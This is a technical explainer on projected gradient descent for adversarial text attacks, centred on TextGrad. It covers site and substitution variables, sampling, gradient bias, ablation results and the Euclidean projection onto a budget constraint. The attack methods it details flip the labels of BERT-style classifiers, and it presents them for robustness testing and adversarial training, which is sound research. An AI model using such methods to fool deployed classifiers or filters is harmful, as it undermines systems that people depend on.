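# Projected Gradient Descent for Adversarial Text: Constraint Sets, Euclidean Projections and Convergence in Few Steps

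## Background: attacks on text models and projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) minimises a function whose variables must stay inside a set of allowed values, called the constraint set. Each iteration takes a step in the direction in which the function falls fastest, then moves to the nearest allowed point. Machine-learning researchers use PGD mostly to find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Researchers can measure a model's robustness by finding such examples, and developers can train the model on them to make it more robust.

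PGD first became a standard attack on image classifiers. Text is harder to attack this way because words are discrete, and a gradient step can end at a point between them that corresponds to no word. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) adapted PGD to text classifiers in *TEXTGRAD* and found that five steps were enough to outperform the search-based attacks in their comparison. Other gradient attacks on text run for a hundred steps or many more.

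### What a text classifier computes

Suppose a classifier labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the review is "the food was good". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an index, which can also be written as a one-hot vector. This vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's index and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by a large matrix selects one row, the token embedding, which is the vector the model uses to represent the token internally. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on real numbers.

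The model's final layer outputs logits, one unnormalised score per class. Suppose a positive review gets logits of 2.0 for "positive" and −1.0 for "negative" (invented numbers). The softmax function turns these into probabilities, giving e²/(e² + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.95 for "positive". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is about 0.05 here. Suppose an attacker then replaces "good" with "decent" and the logits change to −0.2 and 0.3. The probability of "positive" drops to 0.38, the loss rises to 0.97 and the predicted label flips to "negative", although a reader would still call the review favourable.

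An attacker needs white-box access to use gradients, meaning access to the model's parameters as well as its outputs. One backward pass then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of every embedding or one-hot vector. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the scores.

### PGD on images

An image is a vector x of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the general update is

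x ← Π(x − η∇f(x)),

where f is the function to minimise and η the step size. Π is the Euclidean projection: it maps a point a to the point of the constraint set that lies closest to it, the one that minimises ‖x − a‖². An attacker who wants a high loss L sets f = −L. The constraint set is normally a small box around the original image, containing every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Projecting onto a box is easy. The squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, each term can be minimised on its own, and so the projection just clips every pixel to its permitted interval (and to the range from 0 to 1).

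The source that made PGD the reference attack is Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, though multi-step gradient attacks already existed. Their version keeps only the sign of each derivative,

x ← Π(x + α sign(∇L(x))),

so that every pixel with a non-zero derivative moves by the same amount α. This makes the step size simpler to choose. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, still uses this update, with 20 steps and α set to a quarter of ε. Take ε = 0.1 and a pixel that starts at 0.50 with a derivative that stays positive. After four steps of 0.025 it stands at 0.60. The fifth step carries it to 0.625, and the projection puts it back at 0.60.

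The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the special case with one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed it as

x + ε sign(∇L(x)),

which is PGD started at the original image with α = ε. The step ends on the edge of the box, so only the clipping to the range from 0 to 1 is left for the projection to do. If the loss were exactly linear inside the box, no attack could do better: the change in loss would be a sum of products, derivative times pixel change, and each product is largest when the pixel moves the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. These contributions add up. For a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, so with 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05 it shifts by almost 4, and no single pixel has moved by more than 0.1. Goodfellow and his co-authors took this to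 be the main cause of adversarial examples.

How well the linear approximation holds depends on ε. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran FGSM and 20-step PGD on a classifier of handwritten digits with 98.63% accuracy on clean images. At ε = 0.02 the two attacks had almost the same effect, with accuracy falling to 97.67% under FGSM and 97.58% under PGD. At ε = 0.15 it fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD. More PGD steps might have widened the gap, since 20 steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.20 and the box at ε = 0.15 is 0.30 wide.

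A gradient method can also get stuck at one of the loss's many local maxima. To avoid this, attackers usually start at a random point of the box and repeat the whole run from new random points. These repetitions are called restarts, and the attacker counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Durgule uses three restarts. Hou and colleagues apply restarts to text, using up to ten when no text from the first run fools the model.

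On images, the starting point has a fairly small effect on the result of PGD. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, it reached maxima that were far apart but had similar loss values, and the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. In the digit experiment of Hummel and colleagues, accuracy at ε = 0.15 ranged only from 32.36% to 32.54% over five random starts. These figures are averages over images, though, and different images may fail in different runs, which is why restarts can strengthen an attack. Against a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, 40-step PGD left 93.2% accuracy with one start and 90.4% with twenty, while 100 steps with one start left 91.8%. For a classifier of clothing images without such training, Durgule found that failures clustered immediately after the first update, so the number of steps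 an attack needs depends partly on the model.

### Where the recipe fails on text

The first problem is that a point between two tokens is not a word. Token indices are arbitrary labels, so adding 0.3 to one means nothing. One-hot vectors do have useful gradients, but a step along them produces a mixture such as 0.7 of "good" and 0.3 of "bad", which is not a token. *PerturbScore* (2023) notes that in language, unlike in vision, continuous perturbations can only be applied to embeddings. But according to *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019), perturbed embeddings typically match no entry in the embedding dictionary either.

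Rounding perturbed embeddings to the nearest tokens can undo the attack. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports perturbations that changed the embeddings substantially but left the original token nearest at each position, so rounding would return the original sentence.

A relaxation replaces a yes-or-no variable with a number between 0 and 1 so that gradients can be computed. Discretisation turns the relaxed values back into tokens. The relaxation gap is the difference between the loss at the relaxed point and the loss of the resulting text. A large gap can cancel all the progress made by the gradient steps.

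The second problem is that a token cannot change by a small amount, whereas a pixel in an ordinary digital image can change by 1/255 of its range. Two different one-hot vectors differ by 1 in two entries, so a box of radius below 1 around a sentence contains no other sentence of the same length. Embeddings lie closer together, but not arbitrarily close. For BERT-tiny, a small version of the language model BERT, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove guarantees that hold while no coordinate of an embedding moves by more than 0.001 to 0.002. They put this at 3 to 7% of the nearest token swap, so even that swap must move some coordinate by roughly 0.03. A gradient describes the loss very near a point, and every token swap moves outside that region.

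Finally, a small ε more or less ensures that a person sees the same picture, but a limit on distance does not ensure that a text keeps its meaning. The natural limit in text is an attack budget, the largest number k of positions that may change, and a budget of one already permits "the food was bad". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) shows the problem with the same swap in a film review. The swap changes the review's sentiment, so a model that changes its label is right. Distance between word representations is not a reliable guide to meaning, and neither are a language model's suggestions, since BERT proposes antonyms as readily as synonyms.

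Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, therefore require an adversarial text to do more than fool the model: people should still give it the original label, it should mean the same, and it should read naturally. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) likewise treats edit distance as one constraint among several, alongside semantics, grammaticality and whether the text arouses suspicion. Published attacks often fail to meet these standards. In a crowdsourced evaluation for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters tended to disagree that the attacks' replacement words preserved the meaning.

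### Search-based attacks

Most robustness tests for text have avoided the problem by using only real words. A search-based attack tries discrete replacements and keeps those that help. Such attacks are still in regular use. For example, *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests a detector of adversarial texts against TextFooler, BAE and two other word-level attacks. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE-R need only black-box access. They rank the positions in a text by their effect on the output, then try replacements greedily in that order.

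TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn and ranks the words mainly by how far the correct label's score falls. For each word, it collects up to 50 close synonyms using word embeddings designed for finding synonyms, then discards those that have a different part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar to the original. If any remaining candidates flip the label, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise, it substitutes the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

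*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking each one instead of deleting it. Its replacement candidates are BERT's most probable tokens at each position, computed in a single pass over the unmasked sentence. Because the original word is part of the input, the candidates stay closer to it in meaning. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

BAE-R, introduced in *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), ranks words by the effect of deleting them, then hides the word to be replaced before BERT suggests replacements. The suggestions fit the surrounding grammar but may contradict the hidden word. *BAE* gives the example of "bad" replacing "good" in "the food was good". Filters for sentence similarity and part of speech have to catch such cases.

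Greedy search chooses changes one word at a time, so it can miss a pair of changes that works only in combination. It also has to run the model on every candidate, and TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per film review against BERT.

HotFlip uses the gradient to cut that number down. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it for single characters and then extended it to words. Swapping token a for token b at position i subtracts 1 from one entry of the one-hot vector and adds 1 to another, so the estimated change in loss is

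∂L/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂L/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾.

One forward and one backward pass give all these differences. For a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that covers about 600,000 swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own run of the model. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions and recomputes the gradient after each swap. Its estimates use the same linear approximation as FGSM but apply it to a jump between tokens, so they can be badly wrong. HotFlip also chooses a real token after every gradient computation, whereas PGD on relaxed variables can keep several candidates under consideration, and Hou and colleagues optimise the choice of positions along with the choice of tokens.

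### Measuring an attack

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs for which the attack succeeds. The rate depends on which texts are counted in the denominator. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test texts right and an attack flips 720 of those, the ASR is 80% over the 900 correctly classified texts. The formula in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set and would give 72%. Some papers instead report the accuracy that remains after the attack, here 18%. Hou and colleagues appear to divide by the correctly classified texts. Their BERT classifier falls from 93.14% to 15.98% accuracy under TextFooler, which gives exactly the 82.84% ASR they list.

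Perplexity is the usual proxy for fluency. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. If every token had probability 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Lower values usually mean more fluent text, but they depend on the scoring model (GPT-2 XL for Hou and colleagues), so values from different models are not comparable. Perplexity also does not measure meaning. For example, "the food was bad" is about as fluent as the original.

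## Choosing where to change a text and what to put there

An attack on "the food was good" requires choosing which positions to change and which token to put at each. TextFooler makes these choices one after the other. TextGrad (Hou et al., ICLR 2023) gives each choice its own variables and uses PGD to adjust both sets at once. An unrelated method also called TextGrad, from *Automatic “Differentiation” via Text* (2024), uses written feedback instead of numerical gradients to improve systems built from language models.

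### Site and substitution variables

For a text of L tokens, the site variable zᵢ is 1 if the attacker changes position i and 0 otherwise. Each position has its own list of m candidate tokens, sᵢ₁ to sᵢₘ, and the substitution variable uᵢ is a one-hot vector that marks one of them. Hou and colleagues write the perturbed text as

x′ = (1 − z) ∘ x + z ∘ ŝ,

where x holds the token indices of the original, ∘ multiplies position by position, and ŝᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼsᵢⱼ is the index of the chosen candidate. The rule 1ᵀz ≤ k keeps the number of changed positions within the attack budget, and the rule 1ᵀuᵢ = 1 selects exactly one candidate per position. Suppose the candidates for "good" are "decent" and "fine". Then z = (0, 0, 0, 1) and u₄ = (1, 0) give "the food was decent".

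Trying every combination is out of the question. A text of 20 tokens with 50 candidates per position and a budget of five has almost five trillion variants with exactly five changes. The relaxation replaces them with 20 site variables and 1,000 substitution entries, all between 0 and 1, in two constraint sets:

C₁: 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and 1ᵀz ≤ k

C₂: 0 ≤ uᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every i and j, and 1ᵀuᵢ = 1 for every i

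In C₂, each uᵢ lies on the probability simplex. Both sets are convex, meaning the straight line between any two points in a set stays inside it. Every point outside a set therefore has a single nearest point in it, so the Euclidean projection is well defined.

Since token indices are arbitrary labels and cannot be averaged, the formula for x′ makes sense for relaxed values only if x and ŝ hold one-hot vectors or embeddings. Position i then enters the model as

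eᵢ = (1 − zᵢ) E(xᵢ) + zᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ E(sᵢⱼ),

where E(t) is the embedding of token t. At z₄ = 0.5 this is the midpoint between the embeddings of "good" and "decent". The model can compute a loss from it, and the loss has derivatives with respect to z and u.

Hou and colleagues use these derivatives but avoid running the model on midpoints. They define the objective as the loss on the text produced when an operator B turns the relaxed variables back into 0s and 1s. PGD still moves through the relaxed sets.

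### From graph edges to program tokens to text

The site variables go back to an attack on graph neural networks, which are models that classify the nodes of a network, such as documents linked by citations. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, attacked these models by adding and removing edges. They gave every pair of nodes a variable that is 1 if the attacker flips the edge between them, and wrote the perturbed graph as

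A′ = A + C ∘ S.

A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each existing edge, and S records which entries of A the attacker flips. C is +1 where the attacker could add an edge and −1 where the attacker could remove one. Xu and colleagues limited the total number of flips, relaxed each flip to a number between 0 and 1, and ran PGD on the relaxed problem. Their constraint set is the same as C₁.

Graphs are an easier case than text in two ways. Flipping an edge leaves nothing further to choose, so the attack needs no substitution variables. A partial change is also meaningful, because the network multiplies a neighbour's features by the weight of the connecting edge, and a weight of 0.5 reduces that neighbour's influence. Xu and colleagues could therefore compute gradients at the relaxed point in every iteration and convert the values to 0s and 1s only at the end.

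In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) added the second decision. They attacked a model that predicts a function's name from its body. The attacker may rename variables, parameters and object fields, replace True or False with an equivalent expression, or insert print statements and dead code. Each site takes a token from a shared vocabulary, and the perturbed program is (1 − z)·P + z·u, where P and u are one-hot vectors. All occurrences of a variable name share one decision, so the renaming stays consistent.

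In their experiments, optimising the sites jointly with the tokens strengthened the attack on Python programs but made little difference on Java programs. An earlier attack chose sites at random and optimised only the tokens. With one site, it made the model get wrong 19.87% of the name tokens it had previously got right in Python programs, and with five sites 37.50%. Joint optimisation raised these figures to 23.32% and 41.95%. On Java programs, it raised them only from 22.93% to 23.26% for one site and from 33.16% to 33.65% for five. Choosing good sites can help, but a plain joint optimisation does not always find them.

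Hou and colleagues applied the formulation to text in TextGrad. Sijia Liu co-authored all three papers, and the last two use nearly the same notation. Unlike the attack on programs, TextGrad restricts each position to a short list of candidates, adds a loss term that rewards fluent text, and samples discrete texts at every iteration instead of only at the end.

### The candidate list

A variable can be given any new name without changing what the program does, so Srikant and colleagues could offer the whole vocabulary at every site. Most tokens would ruin a sentence, so Hou and colleagues collect candidates as BERT-ATTACK does, taking a masked language model's m most probable tokens at each position of the unmasked text. They match the language model to the classifier under attack, using RoBERTa to generate candidates for a RoBERTa classifier. In their experiments, a greedy search that shares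 TextGrad's candidates has 50 per position, which makes each uᵢ 600 times shorter than it would be with a 30,000-token vocabulary.

Several filters narrow the choice further. A part-of-speech check allows the attack to replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The attack also neither replaces nor inserts stop-words, which are very common words such as "the" and "was". In "the food was good", it can therefore change only "food" and "good". It uses WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words, to remove antonyms of the original word, so "bad" cannot replace "good". It also drops sub-words, which are tokens that are only pieces of words.

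All this happens before the optimisation begins, and every text that PGD later draws automatically satisfies these rules. One drawback is that the language model evaluates each candidate alongside the original neighbouring words, so a replacement for "good" may suit a sentence about food but sound odd once the attack has also replaced "food". Because the positions are fixed, the attack also cannot insert or delete words, a limitation that Hou and colleagues acknowledge.

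### One iteration

TextGrad treats the relaxed values as probabilities. In each iteration it does the following:

1. It draws a text. Position i changes with probability zᵢ, and if it changes, candidate j takes its place with probability uᵢⱼ.
2. It runs the model on that text and computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to z and u.
3. It repeats these two steps until it has R = 20 texts, and averages the derivatives.
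4. It scales each of the two averaged gradients to length 1 and takes a step of size 0.8 against it.
5. It projects z onto C₁ and each uᵢ onto C₂.

TextGrad runs 20 iterations by default, then draws 20 final texts from the resulting probabilities. It returns the text with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2 among those that fool the classifier. If none fools it, TextGrad restarts.

The margin loss in step 2 is the logit of the originally predicted class minus the highest logit of any other class, or zero if that difference is negative. "The food was good" has invented logits of 2.0 and −1.0, so its loss is 3.0. For "the food was decent", with logits of −0.2 and 0.3, the difference is −0.5, so the loss is 0. The fluency term is added to this loss.

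To see what the derivatives look like, suppose the budget is one, the site variables of "food" and "good" both stand at 0.5, and the attack draws "the food was fine". Let the logits be 0.6 and −0.2, which gives a loss of 0.8. One backward pass yields g, the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding at position 4, and the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂uᵢⱼ = zᵢ g·E(sᵢⱼ) and ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ = g·(E(drawn candidate) − E(xᵢ)).

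Suppose the product of g with a word's embedding is 1.4 for "good", −0.9 for "decent" and 0.1 for "fine". The derivatives for u₄ are then −0.9 for "decent" and 0.1 for "fine", so a descent step moves probability from "fine" to "decent". The derivative for z₄ is 0.1 − 1.4 = −1.3, so the step also makes a change at this position more likely.

These numbers are the same linear estimates that HotFlip uses. The difference of −1.0 between "decent" and "fine" is the predicted change in loss if one replaced the other, while the actual change is −0.8, from 0.8 to 0. TextGrad averages such estimates over 20 texts that differ in several places, and uses them only to shift probabilities rather than to commit to a swap. In Hou and colleagues' experiments against a BERT classifier of film reviews, HotFlip reached an ASR of 56.07% and TextGrad reached 93.51% with the same candidates.

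Now suppose the derivative averaged over all 20 texts is −0.3 for the site variable of "food" and −0.4 for that of "good". Scaling to length 1 gives −0.6 and −0.8, and a step of 0.8 takes the two variables from 0.5 to 0.98 and 1.14. Their sum, 2.12, exceeds the budget of one, so the projection subtracts 0.56 from both and leaves 0.42 and 0.58. Both derivatives were negative, so the step increased both variables, but the budget was already used up and "good" could gain probability only if "food" lost some.

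Because of the cut-off in the loss, a text that already fools the classifier has a loss of exactly zero, as do its close neighbours, so it adds only the fluency term to the gradient. Drawing "the food was decent" would therefore not directly make "decent" more probable. The attack has to learn to favour "decent" from texts that fail, as it did above from "the food was fine".

### Why the gradient is biased

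Since TextGrad draws its texts at random, a natural reading of its objective is the expected loss under the current probabilities. Take a single position with one candidate, and let p be the probability of changing it. The expected loss is

(1 − p) ℓ(0) + p ℓ(1),

where ℓ(0) is the loss of the original text and ℓ(1) the loss of the changed one. Its derivative with respect to p is ℓ(1) − ℓ(0), the difference between the losses of two real texts.

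The derivatives in step 2 instead measure the slope of the loss at a real text as one token's embedding starts to move toward another's. Averaging these slopes treats the random draw as if it returned its own input, so that its derivative is 1. Estimators of this kind are called straight-through estimators, and Hou and colleagues note that theirs is similar. The estimate is correct if the loss is linear between the two texts, but it can be badly off otherwise.

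Suppose the loss between the original and the changed text follows the curve 2 + z − 1.4z². The original has a loss of 2.0 and the changed text a loss of 1.6, so the correct derivative is −0.4 and the attack should raise p. But the slope of the curve is +1 at the original and −1.8 at the changed text. At p = 0.1 the average slope is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0.72,

and a descent step lowers p, away from the better text. At p = 0.5 the average happens to be exactly −0.4.

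Drawing more texts does not remove this error. With 20 draws instead of one, the noise in the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 4.5, but in this example the average still settles at 0.72. Some unbiased estimators use only the losses of the drawn texts, without derivatives, but they tend to be much noisier, and they lose the information about all the other candidates that a single backward pass provides.

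Xu and colleagues, who work on graphs, instead compute the gradient at the relaxed point. This gradient is exact, but it is the gradient of the loss on a mixture. For text, the relaxation gap may be large because language models are not trained on mixtures of embeddings. TextGrad evaluates the model on inputs it can actually receive, but its gradient is inexact. Deciding which error is worse takes experiments as well as mathematics, so the ablation below matters.

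### How the two decisions interfere

The formula for eᵢ multiplies zᵢ by uᵢⱼ. Srikant and colleagues call this product a bilinear term, because it is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, and list it among the reasons the problem is hard. Hou and colleagues also name the "strong coupling" between location and content as a central difficulty. Whether a position is worth changing depends on the token that would go there, and the attack can find a good token for a position only if it sometimes changes that position.

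The derivative ∂ℓ/∂uᵢⱼ = zᵢ g·E(sᵢⱼ) shows the second half of that dependence. When a draw leaves position i unchanged, zᵢ is 0 and the derivative is zero for every candidate at that position. None of those candidates appears in the text, so a small shift among them cannot affect the loss. This happens more often when the site variable is small. If an attack spreads a budget of five evenly over 20 positions, each position has a site variable of 0.25, and the chance that none of 20 draws changes a given position is only about 0.3%. With a site variable of 0.05, the chance is 36%. The attack is therefore slow to improve its choice among the candidates at a position once the site variable there has become small.

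A position can therefore drop out before the attack has found its best candidate. Suppose one candidate would lower the loss by 1 and another would raise it by 2, both have probability 0.5, and the loss is otherwise linear. On average a change raises the loss by 0.5, so PGD lowers the site variable. From a start at 0.1, with a step size of 0.2 and no rescaling of the gradient, the site variable reaches 0 after one step, while the better candidate's probability has risen only to 0.53. A change would still raise the loss on average, so the site variable stays at 0, and the candidates no longer receive any gradient that could shift their probabilities. From a start at 0.5, the better candidate's probability rises to 0.77 within two steps. A change then lowers the loss on average, and the site variable begins to climb.

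Restarts are one remedy, since a position passed over in one run can be chosen from a different start. Srikant and colleagues tried another, alternating optimisation, which updates z while u stays fixed, then u while z stays fixed. Each iteration takes twice as much computation. They argue that it explores the loss more aggressively and so avoids some poor local optima. In the example above, though, it would help only if the tokens were updated first, and Srikant and colleagues update the sites first.

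Neither approach on its own was clearly better in their results. With five sites, alternating reached 43.53% on Python programs and the joint update reached 41.95%, but on Java alternating reached 33.41% and the joint update 33.65%. With one site, alternating was slightly worse on Python and almost three points better on Java.

The results changed when Srikant and colleagues smoothed the loss. Randomised smoothing adds a small random vector to the variables, computes the loss there, and averages over ten such vectors. This flattens narrow bumps that would send a gradient step in the wrong direction. Smoothing only u gave most of the benefit. With smoothing, alternating updates beat the joint update in all four comparisons, and the alternating result for five sites on Python rose from 43.53% to 51.68%.

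TextGrad uses the joint update and computes both gradients from the same 20 texts. Like smoothing, it averages the gradient over many randomly drawn points. Its points are whole texts that can lie far apart, whereas smoothing uses points within a distance of 0.01 from the current relaxed point.

### Draws that exceed the budget

The projection guarantees that the site variables sum to at most k, but a draw can still change more than k positions. For example, if z = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and k = 2, the sum is exactly 2, so the point lies in C₁. Drawing each position independently gives 16 equally likely outcomes, of which four change three positions and one changes all four. Five of the 16 outcomes, or 31%, therefore exceed the budget.

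Draws can also exceed the budget in longer texts. With 20 positions at 0.25 each and a budget of five, about 38% of draws change six or more positions. The share of draws over budget falls as PGD pushes the variables toward 0 and 1. For z = (0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05) and k = 2, it is 9%. When the site variables sum to exactly k, at most half of draws exceed the budget, because k is also the median number of changes.

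Xu and colleagues deal with this in their final step by drawing a number of binary vectors and returning the one with the lowest loss among those within the budget. GreatX, a software library that implements their attack, makes 20 draws by default and skips any that flip too many edges. The chance that all 20 are over the budget is below one in a million. As a safeguard, PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.rbcd_attack*, which implements a later attack on graphs, first tries the k entries with the highest values, a choice that cannot exceed the budget. It then makes random draws, again skipping those that are too large.

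TextGrad can draw texts with more than k changes both during the iterations and in the 20 final draws. During the iterations this does little harm, since each draw only contributes to a gradient, although that gradient then describes a text the attacker may not use. The final draws matter more because one of them becomes the adversarial example. Hou and colleagues choose the draw with the lowest perplexity among those that fool the classifier, and they describe no check on the number of changes. If there is none, k limits only the expected number of changes, not the actual number, and the comparison with attacks that keep strictly to the budget is slightly unfair.

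TextGrad's results at different budgets suggest how large the effect is. Against BERT on film reviews, its ASR is 93.51% when it may change 25% of the words and 95.81% at 30%, which is one more word in a sentence of 20. The best competing attack, BERT-ATTACK, reaches 92.03% at 30%, below TextGrad's result at 25%. An occasional extra word would not explain TextGrad's lead on this dataset, though a draw can overshoot by more than one. Choosing the text with the lowest perplexity probably also favours draws with fewer changes.

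### What restarts and sampling contribute

Hou and colleagues measured how much the restarts and the random sampling contribute by switching off first the restarts and then both. The table gives the ASR in per cent against BERT on five datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, AG News contains news articles sorted by topic, and the other three involve judging how two pieces of text relate. The last column is for the greedy search that uses the same candidates as TextGrad.

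| Dataset | Full TextGrad | Without restarts | Without restarts and sampling | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.51 | 90.27 | 78.30 | 87.79 |
| MNLI-m | 94.08 | 91.90 | 85.44 | 88.17 |
| RTE | 71.91 | 67.42 | 58.99 | 60.67 |
| QNLI | 70.48 | 65.26 | 55.05 | 67.95 |
| AG News | 74.51 | 68.87 | 54.23 | 60.35 |

Sampling matters more than restarts on all five datasets. On SST-2, removing the restarts loses 3.2 points, and then removing the sampling loses another 12.0. On the other four datasets, removing the restarts loses 2.2 to 5.6 points, and then removing the sampling loses another 6.5 to 14.6.

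The restarts add little partly because most attacks do not need them. Hou and colleagues report an average of only 1.6 to 1.8 restarts. Restarting succeeds on a third of the SST-2 texts where a single run fails, and on 14% to 27% of such texts in the other datasets. So some failures come from an unlucky start, as one would expect from the coupling between sites and tokens, but most remain after restarting.

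Without sampling, TextGrad does worse than greedy search on all five datasets, although both choose from the same candidates. Relaxing the variables and following the gradient is evidently not enough on its own. With sampling but without restarts, TextGrad beats greedy search on every dataset except QNLI.

The reason sampling helps so much is less clear. One explanation is that the gradients come from real texts, which avoids the relaxation gap. Another is that the full attack averages 20 gradients per iteration. Smoothing helped the attack on programs even though no gradient was computed on a real program. The final draws may also help. If each fooled the classifier with a probability of only 0.1, at least one of 20 independent draws would succeed 88% of the time, so the attack can work long before its probabilities settle on a single text. Hou and colleagues do not specify how the version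 without sampling produces its final text, and their ablation does not separate these explanations. A version that averaged 20 gradients at slightly perturbed relaxed points and kept the 20 final draws would show how much using real texts contributes.

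## Euclidean projection onto the budget and the simplex

A gradient step can leave the constraint sets in several ways. In the example above, it took one site variable above 1 and the sum of the site variables above the budget. The Euclidean projection undoes such violations with the smallest possible move. If the step ends at a for the site variables and at bᵢ for the candidates of position i, the projection solves

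minimise ½‖z − a‖² + ½ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − bᵢ‖², subject to z ∈ C₁ and u ∈ C₂.

The factor ½ does not affect the solution and makes the derivatives simpler.

Srikant and colleagues point out that this problem splits into one problem for z and one for each uᵢ. The objective is a sum with a separate term for each of them, and every constraint concerns either z alone or a single uᵢ, so the choice of z does not affect the best uᵢ. For a text of 20 tokens with 50 candidates each, one problem with 1,020 variables becomes one problem with 20 variables and 20 problems with 50 variables each. The product of zᵢ and uᵢⱼ made the two decisions hard to optimise together, but it appears only in the loss, which the projection does not involve.

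Each of the small problems has a single solution because the sets are convex. If two different points in a set were equally close, their midpoint would also be in the set and would be closer.

### The budget

Without the budget, C₁ would be a box, and the projection would replace each aᵢ with clip(aᵢ), its value clipped to the range from 0 to 1, as it does with pixels. If the clipped values sum to at most k, they are already the projection onto C₁. For example, with k = 2, a = (0.9, 0.6, −0.2, 0.4) projects to (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0.4), which sums to 1.9.

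With k = 1 the sum is too large, and some entries have to shrink further. The standard tool for this is a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces a hard limit with a price. Let μ ≥ 0 be the price of one unit of budget. The Lagrangian adds the cost of overspending to the squared distance:

½‖z − a‖² + μ(1ᵀz − k).

For a fixed μ, this is again a sum with one term per position. Apart from constants, the term for position i is

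½(zᵢ − aᵢ)² + μzᵢ = ½(zᵢ − (aᵢ − μ))² + constant,

so the best value in [0, 1] is clip(aᵢ − μ). Every position pays the same price, which is why the projection subtracts the same number from every entry.

It remains to find the right price. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are a general test for the solution of a problem with constraints. Here they require that

- z minimises the Lagrangian over the box, so zᵢ = clip(aᵢ − μ);
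- z respects the budget, so 1ᵀz ≤ k;
- the price is not negative, so μ ≥ 0;
- the price is zero unless z uses up the budget, so μ(1ᵀz − k) = 0.

A point z that passes this test is the projection of a onto C₁. To see why, let y be any other point of C₁. Since y is within the budget, the term μ(1ᵀy − k) is zero or negative, so ½‖y − a‖² is at least as large as the Lagrangian at y. The Lagrangian at y is at least as large as the Lagrangian at z, because z minimises the Lagrangian. At z the term μ(1ᵀz − k) is zero, so the Lagrangian equals ½‖z − a‖². Therefore no point of C₁ is closer to a than z.

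Xu and colleagues derive the projection this way for their attack on graphs, and Hou and colleagues use the same formula in TextGrad. If the values clip(aᵢ) sum to at most k, then μ = 0. Otherwise, μ is the positive number for which the values clip(aᵢ − μ) sum to k.

In the example with k = 1, that number is 0.3. Subtracting it from (0.9, 0.6, −0.2, 0.4) gives (0.6, 0.3, −0.5, 0.1), and clipping gives (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.1), which sums to 1.

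The subtraction has to start from the original values, because clipping them first can change the result when an entry is above 1. In the earlier example, the step ended at 0.98 for "food" and 1.14 for "good", and the projection with μ = 0.56 gave 0.42 and 0.58. Clipping first would have given 0.98 and 1, and subtracting 0.49 from each would have left 0.49 and 0.51, reducing the lead of "good" from 0.16 to 0.02.

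### Finding μ

As μ rises, each value clip(aᵢ − μ) falls continuously or stays the same, so bisection can find the μ at which their sum equals k. Bisection keeps an interval that contains this μ, computes the sum at the midpoint and discards the half that cannot contain it. Xu and colleagues start with the interval from min(a) − 1 to max(a). At the lower end, every aᵢ − μ is at least 1, so the sum equals the number of positions. At the upper end, no aᵢ − μ is positive, so the sum is 0.

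In the example the interval runs from −1.2 to 0.9, and the first four steps look like this:

| Interval for μ | Midpoint | Sum at the midpoint | Half to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to 0.9 | −0.15 | 2.30 | upper |
| −0.15 to 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.78 | lower |
| −0.15 to 0.375 | 0.1125 | 1.56 | upper |
| 0.1125 to 0.375 | 0.2438 | 1.17 | upper |

Each step halves the interval, so an error of at most ξ takes log₂(width/ξ) steps, rounded up. The width here is 2.1, so an error of at most 10⁻⁴ takes 15 steps, since log₂(21,000) ≈ 14.4. The interval could start at 0, because μ is positive whenever the search is needed, but that would save only one step.

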